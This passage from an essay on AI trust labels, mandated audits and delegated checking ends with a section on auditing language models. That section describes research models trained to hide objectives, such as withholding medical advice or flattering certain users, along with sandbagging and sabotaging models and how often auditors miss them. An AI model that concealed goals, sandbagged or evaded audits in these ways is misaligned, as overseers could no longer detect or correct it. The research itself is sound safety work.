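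People seldom have all the relevant evidence, so the little they have can count for too much, a weakness Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". Users are especially at risk because they may see only an accuracy figure or a certificate. Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to look for. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate their rights even if the figure was correct.

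Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that accuracy isn't enough even for someone who cares only about results, because people may use an accurate system badly. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they made less effort.

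These results show that auditors need to test how people perform with a system as well as how the system performs alone. They are weaker evidence for explanations, because Buijsman acknowledges that lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions. He expects better explanations to help more. He cites a few studies in which explanations that made checking easier reduced overreliance, including Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments.

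His stronger argument is that people need to know the reasoning behind a decision to correct mistakes in it. Someone who disagrees with a decision may accept all the facts and dispute only the reasoning, and she can't do that without knowing what it was. But Buijsman concludes that people need only be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do even when an opaque model has helped. One health insurer, for example, uses a model to score claims and automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee reviews each of the rest without any help from AI, so whoever rejects a claim can say why.

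The insurance arrangement is a good form of delegation because the claimant needs an explanation only if her claim is denied, and can then get one from the person who decided. But it doesn't explain why her claim went to review. If the model sent more claims from one group of customers to employees, that group would wait longer for its money, and no employee could explain the difference. The company would have to compare how often each group's claims went to review.

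Whether an opaque model is acceptable therefore depends largely on what people count on it to do. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis mainly needs evidence that the model works for patients like her, and Epic's sepsis model shows that she can't assume this from tests elsewhere. A person who has lost a benefit or a job needs reasons that apply to her own case, which average accuracy can't provide. Neither has to settle whether anyone can trust software in Koskinen's moral sense, but both depend on someone having done the right checks and need a way to find out whether that happened.

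### What labels do to trust

A certification label is the simplest way to pass on the result of an audit. Scharowski and colleagues tested the Digital Trust Label through interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 people chosen to match the census. A Swiss foundation developed the label for digital services in general. To get it, a company volunteers for an outside audit, and a separate committee checks the auditors' report. The company must fix any problems before it gets the label, which lasts three years and requires two more audits in that time.

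| What auditors check | Number of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | The company encrypts data in transit |
| Data protection | 8 | The company takes responsibility for managing data properly |
| Reliability | 9 | The company keeps the service running |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | The company treats all users equally |

Survey participants considered six uses of AI. Three had low stakes (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices), and three had high stakes (diagnosing illness, choosing whom to hire and approving loans). The label significantly increased participants' trust and their willingness to use the AI for both sets of uses, and the increases were larger when the stakes were high. Participants also said they wanted labels more for the high-stakes uses.

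The label may have raised trust in things it didn't cover. Twenty of its 35 criteria concern security and data protection, and Scharowski and colleagues' example of reliability is keeping the service running rather than giving correct answers. A medical system could meet such criteria and still be wrong about many patients. Some interviewees seem to have understood this. They thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but the study found that worries about a model's performance were harder for a label to address. In terms of Jacovi and colleagues' "contract", the label could justify trust that the company will protect a patient's data, but it does much less to justify trust in the diagnosis.

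The survey also couldn't show whether the extra trust was justified. The systems were hypothetical, so people had nothing to gain or lose, and the researchers did not compare good systems with bad ones. Each person answered both with and without the label, which may have made it obvious what the researchers were studying. The effect may have been larger for high stakes only because people trusted those systems less to begin with, which left more room for an increase.

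Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result in *In Seal We Trust?*. Seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but people who trusted the organisation behind the seal trusted the system more. We would expect this if people were delegating the check, since a seal from an unknown organisation gives them little reason to trust the system. It could also mean that some people are more trusting of both organisations and AI. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

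People disagree about who should issue labels. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred independent audits, but *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed preferences in interviews about labels for AI models. According to the preprint, one person wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others valued being able to use the certification framework themselves, partly because they could then check that it worked as they expected. Wanting to do some of the checking, rather than leaving it all to a central body, is reasonable for people with the skills.

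The interviews also suggest that a label can change what people care about. Fischer and colleagues report that their labels nudged people's priorities towards sustainability. A certifier that puts energy use on a label but leaves out error rates could therefore lead people to think less about errors.

Surveys find wide support for independent checks. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, most people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as independent assurance. But saying this in a survey commits them to nothing, and they may behave differently when they have to weigh a label against price or convenience. People say they open the sources of AI answers far more often than browsing records suggest they do.

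In a better experiment, people would use real systems of varying quality, and researchers would award labels based on a real test. The researchers could then see whether the labels helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Making a label hard for bad systems to get

Like any other signal, a label is evidence of reliability only if bad systems get it less often than good ones. The auditor's skill affects this, and so does which companies apply.

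Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) shows that trusting a certificate can be worse than ignoring it. He found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved the seal, so bad sites could get it easily, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable.

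Even a fairly good audit can attract the wrong applicants. Take the auditor who approves 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones, and suppose a label is worth $100,000 in extra sales. These figures are only illustrative. A company's expected gain from applying is:

expected gain = chance of approval × value of the label − cost of the audit

If the audit costs $20,000, the maker of a reliable system can expect to gain $70,000 and the maker of an unreliable one $10,000, so both will apply. If it costs $40,000, the maker of the reliable system still gains $50,000, but the maker of the unreliable one loses $10,000. Only reliable systems would then apply, and every label would be deserved even though the auditor is no better. In practice, a high price would also keep out small companies with good systems, and some companies don't know how reliable their own systems are.

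The price of an audit would also have to rise with the value of the label. If a label on a medical or hiring system is worth $200,000, the maker of an unreliable system can again expect to gain $20,000 from a $40,000 audit. Scharowski and colleagues found that labels increased trust most when the stakes were high. If this carries over to real purchases, labels will be worth most to makers of unreliable systems in the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

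Publishing failed audits could work better than raising the price. Suppose a published failure costs a company $50,000 in lost business. The maker of the unreliable system has a 70% chance of failing, so its expected gain falls by $35,000, to a loss of $15,000. The maker of the reliable system has a 10% chance of failing, so its expected gain falls by only $5,000. Published failures would also give users a record of the auditor's decisions, which Goldman's layperson needs and rarely has.

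A label becomes less informative if companies can reapply after failing. If the maker of an unreliable system can apply up to three times without changing anything, and each audit's result is independent, its chance of getting a label rises from 30% to about 66%. The reliable system's chance rises from 90% to almost 100%. If half of all systems are reliable, a label would then raise a user's confidence that a system is reliable from 50% to only 60%, instead of to 75%. The rule that a company must fix its problems before reapplying prevents this if the repairs are real. If the company only rewrites its documents, the rule does little more than delay the next attempt.

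A label can also become outdated, because a company that updates its model every few months may be selling a quite different system by the next audit. If the auditors return once a year, a system that gets worse just after a visit can keep its label for nearly 12 months, even if the auditors make no mistakes. The certifier could shorten that time by requiring a new test after every major update and suspending the label until the system passes.

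## Two laws that let someone else check: European credit scoring and New York hiring

A company that expects to fail a voluntary audit can choose not to apply for the label, but a law can take away that choice. European data protection law lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision about her, and if the company says the details are secret, a court or regulator can look at them instead. New York City requires employers to publish audits of the software they use to select job applicants. Both laws depend on somebody taking action, though they don't need most people to read anything.

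### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such a company has to explain.

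CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court. It had already sent her a score and told her that certain social and demographic data counted equally toward it, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused on the grounds that the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

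When CK went back to court, it emerged that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. Someone who received the same letter but hadn't been turned down for anything would have had no reason to doubt it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under European law.

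The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. However complicated the system is, the company must give the person a concise explanation that they can easily understand. Sending them the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this standard.

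According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, which differs from the reason many researchers give for explainable AI. The right can therefore succeed even if it leaves her with less trust in the company. The Court also held that if the real assessment differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one.

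The Court said it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is short and useful, but it can be true and still leave out the most important point. Suppose a company requires 60 points and gives an applicant 52. Living in another district would have added 9 points, and being ten years older would have added 12. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she lived in another district, and never mention her age. She could not discover the omission from the explanation.

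Someone with access to the scoring rule could discover it. The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

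This arrangement is a limited form of delegated examination. The judge receives the secret material to decide how much of it CK may see, and the judgment does not require him to test whether the scores predict who pays their bills. He may notice that the explanation doesn't match the formula, but he would probably need an expert to tell him whether the formula is any good.

### How one complaint can protect people who never ask

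The ruling in CK's case also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). On 11 March, 12 days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it. If a credit-scoring company improves its explanations after such a letter, every customer who asks gets the better explanation, including those who have never heard of CK.

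People who never ask for an explanation benefit if someone else's complaint exposes a fault in the scoring rule and the company corrects it. Better explanations alone are not enough for them. Because one scoring rule applies to many people, a single complaint can reveal a fault that affects thousands, which is less likely with a chatbot answer written for one person. For example, if the company had mistakenly given everyone in one district too few points, correcting the rule would help all of them, whereas correcting an error in CK's date of birth would help only her.

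A company might also correct the complainant's score without changing the rule that produced it. An authority can prevent this, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from a company. But the authority has to decide that one person's complaint is worth a wider investigation.

The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the judgment of February 2025, and the Court of Justice then left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. A company can change its scoring rule several times in that time. The people who complain are also unrepresentative, because a refusal gives someone a reason to ask questions, while a person who got a contract on slightly worse terms may never suspect that her score was wrong.

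Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to some decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring and hiring. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR remains the main route in a case like CK's.

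The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, people may find it hard to use until those duties apply.

### The few who read the small print

Lawyers and economists have a theory, called the "informed-minority hypothesis", that a small share of buyers who read the terms can protect the rest in a competitive market without going to court. A seller who can't tell which customers will read the contract has to offer good terms to all of them or lose the ones who read it.

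The size of the minority matters. Suppose a seller makes a profit of m on each sale and could make an extra g by adding an unfair term, but a share r of buyers would read the term and go elsewhere. The unfair term pays if:

(1 − r) × (m + g) > m

With a profit of $20 per sale, if 5% of buyers read the terms and leave, the unfair term pays only if it brings in more than about $1.05 per sale. If 0.2% do, it needs to bring in only a little more than 4 cents.

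The second figure is closer to how people behave. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read no more than a small part. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is reading and understanding the terms, since finding them online takes almost no effort.

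Displaying the terms more prominently would therefore achieve little. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that prominence had little effect on how many shoppers read a software licence. Shoppers who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. If that holds generally, r in the formula is close to zero even when some people read the terms, because those readers don't go elsewhere.

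Software licences may be an unusually hard case. The terms rarely matter to a buyer, and she sees them before anything has gone wrong. A person who has just been refused a phone contract or a loan has a much stronger reason to ask for an explanation, but she has less power as a customer. CK wasn't a customer of Dun & Bradstreet, so she couldn't take her business elsewhere, and the phone company that relied on its assessment had little reason to care whether she found it fair.

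A legal right can work with fewer people demanding explanations than a market needs, because one person with a good case can force a company to act, however little business she brings. But at least one person still has to make the demand. If one affected person in 1,000 did so, a fault affecting 10,000 people would lead to about ten demands, while a fault affecting 500 would more likely than not lead to none. Small groups would therefore get the least protection from other people's complaints, just as they get the least from tests of average accuracy.

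### What New York employers have to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a check even if no one has complained. It covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to help employers hire or promote people. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates they use the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can fine employers who break these rules.

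The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Its members are selected 60% as often as the other group's.

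The audit measures outcomes and doesn't explain why any applicant was rejected. An applicant who reads that her group has a ratio of 0.6 doesn't learn whether the software counted her degree, a gap in her work history or the wording of her CV. The ratio also doesn't show why the groups differ. The software may be unfair, or the applicants in one group may have had less of the experience the job required.

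An impact ratio can still show a disparity that an explanation hides, and anyone can understand it without knowing how the model works. Nobody in Correll and colleagues' experiment fully worked out how the bar exam model made its decisions, but an auditor who compared groups by race and sex together would find that it passed no Black men, an impact ratio of 0.

A good ratio is weaker evidence than a bad one. Software that chose applicants by lottery would usually get ratios near 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless for finding good employees. A ratio also means little when few people apply. In the example with 100 applicants per group, the true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 because of chance alone. If the software had selected three of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from the other, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the true ratio could be anywhere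 from about 0.2 to 1.9.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the software and still comply with Local Law 144, although the figure might help someone who sues under other anti-discrimination laws. The law therefore still depends on audits being available and on people reading them, though those people can be journalists, lawyers or campaigners instead of applicants.

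### What an applicant can infer from a missing audit

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators visited the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, for instance because a person makes the final choice. The study's title refers to this uncertainty, since nobody outside a company can tell whether its audit is missing or was never required. Wright and colleagues warn policymakers about giving companies this much discretion and relying on the public to hold them to account.

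An applicant can infer very little from a missing audit when so few employers post them. Suppose 40 of 100 employers use software that the law covers, and four of those 40 post an audit. Of the 96 employers without one, 36 use the software, so finding no audit should lower her estimate of the chance that an employer uses it only slightly, from 40% to 37.5%. If 38 of the 40 posted audits, only two of the remaining 62 employers would be using the software, and she could be fairly sure that an employer without an audit wasn't.

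She can infer equally little about bias. Suppose half of those 40 employers have biased software, and 10% of the employers with fair software post an audit, compared with 2% of those with biased software. Then about 52% of the employers who use the software and post nothing have biased software, barely more than the 50% she started with. The few posted audits would come mostly from employers with good results, so they would make the software look fairer than it usually is.

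Stronger enforcement would make a missing audit more informative, but the city has enforced the law poorly. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city agency had missed, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and reviewed companies.

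According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had most trouble finding breaches when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. CK knew that a machine had assessed her, but according to the newsletter, New York applicants often don't know when such software has screened them. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on complaints, because an employer that posts nothing keeps applicants from learning that they have something to complain about. Breaking one part of the law therefore makes violations of the rest harder to detect.

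DCI Consulting reports that the city has promised improvements. In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement. RiskTemplate expected the Comptroller's 13 recommendations to push the agency to look for breaches itself, but in April 2026 RiskTemplate still described this as a future change. If the agency regularly inspected employers who post nothing, applicants would have better reason to think that those employers had nothing to audit.

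### Factory auditors in Gujarat

More audits would help applicants only if the auditors told the truth. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this kind of arrangement can go badly wrong and that better rules can greatly improve it.

Gujarat requires factories that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories usually paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, so auditors were probably inventing some of them.

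Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years and left the others under the usual rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the usual rules.
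- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose results were closest to the repeated measurements earned more (52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

A 20% chance of a recheck is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If each factory's results had that chance independently, an auditor who invented results at ten factories would have about an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

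The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some factories under the usual rules, where the auditors didn't expect a check. For soot and other particles in the air, the auditors reported 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A false reading in that range makes a factory appear legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

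Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. This suggests that they already knew how to audit honestly but had lacked a reason to do so.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those under the usual rules. That estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41) and partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories under the usual rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

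The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction, probably because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed factories' behavior only where a serious penalty was likely.

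Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they introduced pay for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not randomize it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could keep a higher fee and go on lying, and rechecks would have less effect if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

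### How far the experiment applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the conflict of interest is the same in AI, and a bias audit should be fairly easy to recheck, because a second auditor with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio. A city could charge a fee to every employer that uses the software and use the money to pay auditors to recheck a random sample of audits.

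But repeating the arithmetic is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where engineers went to the factory and took their own samples. An employer that left some rejected applicants out of its records would mislead both auditors. A proper recheck would start from the software's original logs, or submit made-up applications and record which ones the software selected.

Explanations are harder to recheck than impact ratios because two experts could reasonably disagree about which short summary best describes the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK. An expert could more easily test specific claims, for instance by changing an applicant's address in the scoring system to see whether the score changes as the company says it would.

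Random assignment could also be harder in AI, because an auditor who needs months to understand a complicated system can't easily move to another company every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client, as in financial accounting. But longer assignments also give auditors more time to become friendly with the company.

The experiment is least useful for New York's most obvious problem, which is that most employers publish nothing. About 30% of the factories in Gujarat submitted no audit each year, and the new system didn't significantly change this. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and the researchers suspect that under the usual rules especially dirty factories tended not to submit. Better incentives made auditors more honest about the factories they visited, but inspectors would still have to find the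 employers that should have hired an auditor.

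## Auditors of language models: what they can find and vouch for

An auditor can recheck an impact ratio by repeating a division, but no such formula shows whether a chatbot flatters its users or leaves out advice they need. Auditors of language models therefore often have to look for faults without knowing in advance what they are. Many of the tools they use produce explanations of the model, and users who leave those explanations to an auditor rely on experts to interpret them well.

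### Data scientists who took charts at face value

Early evidence about experts was discouraging. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use SHAP or a similar tool to examine a model. The model predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

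For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular, so these experts were themselves relying on something they had not examined. Because every participant had a tool, the study can't show whether the charts helped or hindered them.

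Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, but they rated it about as ready for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready, though more experienced people were less likely to think so.

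### Flaws that the examiner does not suspect

Examiners may do better when they know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on irrelevant features, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, tests of whether a named concept affects the prediction, and lists of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

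When the researchers knew what they had planted, heat maps and concept tests could reveal the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. Without that knowledge, none of the methods reliably exposed the faulty models. An examiner who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the faulty model's explanations can look much like a sound model's. Heat maps also raised false alarms about models that ignored the planted signals.

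Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only the concept test helped, and only when people had been warned about possible flaws and the flaw was visible. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the general conclusion and argue that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws.

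Whether an examiner finds a problem also depends on which cases she looks at. She would probably have missed the hospital model's reliance on age if she had looked only at heat maps of young patients' X-rays.

Developers can also make explanations look better than the model is, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a sound model.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a language model and asking them to find it. Later studies have often reused a model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how that model acquired its fault.

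Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The faulty chatbot first learned from invented documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 behaviours that reward models supposedly score highly. Some were harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the chatbot to adopt 47 of these behaviours and hide that it was doing so. A user who was not advised to see a doctor might have had no reason to think anything was missing.

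*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found a language model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what the fault was. This shows that auditors can find such a fault, but not how often they would, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also could not repeat the test once they knew the answer.

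Researchers can restart an AI auditor as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the company ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one right answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones for the final report to be right.

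Anthropic credited much of this success to two kinds of tool. One searched the model's training data. The other, a sparse autoencoder, analysed the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often recognise, such as one that is active when the text is about chocolate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the second tool worked only when its own training data included the invented documents. The tool may therefore have been a roundabout way of searching those documents. An outside auditor who can't see a company's training data would not have such documents to train the tool on.

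### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the gap between the original and the rebuilt version:

error = average of (original activation − rebuilt activation)²

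A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says the descriptions are uninformative at first but improve as the reconstruction error falls.

AI auditors with this tool could find the root cause of the chatbot's behaviour without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the chatbot to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the response and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help.

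The tool's descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the descriptions usually got the general theme right and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several points in the text. An auditor who uses the tool therefore has one more explanation to check, though she can test it by questioning the model.

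More access to the training data did not always help. AI auditors that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all of it. The auditors with full access mostly searched the later data, because they expected the fault to have started there.

### Looking inside compared with asking

A single faulty model is a poor basis for choosing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They varied how they trained each behaviour and how hard they trained the model not to admit to it. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

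| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that began the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a standard automated test | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusted activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

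The published figures imply that the five tools that look inside the model averaged about 35%, much the same as conversation alone. The best results came from three techniques for questioning the model in more varied ways, with a second AI system writing the prompts. Without the second system, these techniques did no better than conversation, partly because the auditor used them poorly. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, it never did.

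Some tools did help the auditor find particular faults. One set of models criticised AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the auditor found the fault in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it found the fault in 15 attempts with a tool that wrote the start of the model's answers and did not use the model's internals.

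Tools that looked inside the model did not help the auditor find another fault, which was that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. That clue led the auditor to the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the model's training.

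Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Compared with conversation alone, no tool raised success with the hardest type by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it. Tools can distract an auditor. For example, models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

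In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest when looking inside a model is worthwhile. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten facts. Some models were also trained to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one confidently, and some were not trained to explain their decisions at all. An AI auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

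When the model's explanations were true, auditors who asked for them did at least as well as auditors who used any of the tools for inspecting the model's internals. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit.

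Reasoning traces often leave out what mattered to a model's decision, so an auditor would need to know whether the model's explanations are true before deciding how much to rely on them. She can test an explanation by using it to predict new decisions and checking whether the model makes them, but a false explanation may pass if she tries only a few cases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that when auditors questioned medical models with planted biases, they were more successful at finding a bias the more often the model mentioned it in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

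All of these researchers planted the faults themselves, and planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

### False alarms and clean reports

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. Success was also easier because the auditor could make ten guesses instead of having to commit to one conclusion.

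*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include honest models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse on a test than one could, and it is a serious problem for auditors because it could make a dangerous model appear harmless. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, and classified only one correctly. They wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. Once they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

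Auditors did much better when nobody had tried to hide the fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI auditor examined models together. They caught all three models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Because the test included only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 30%.

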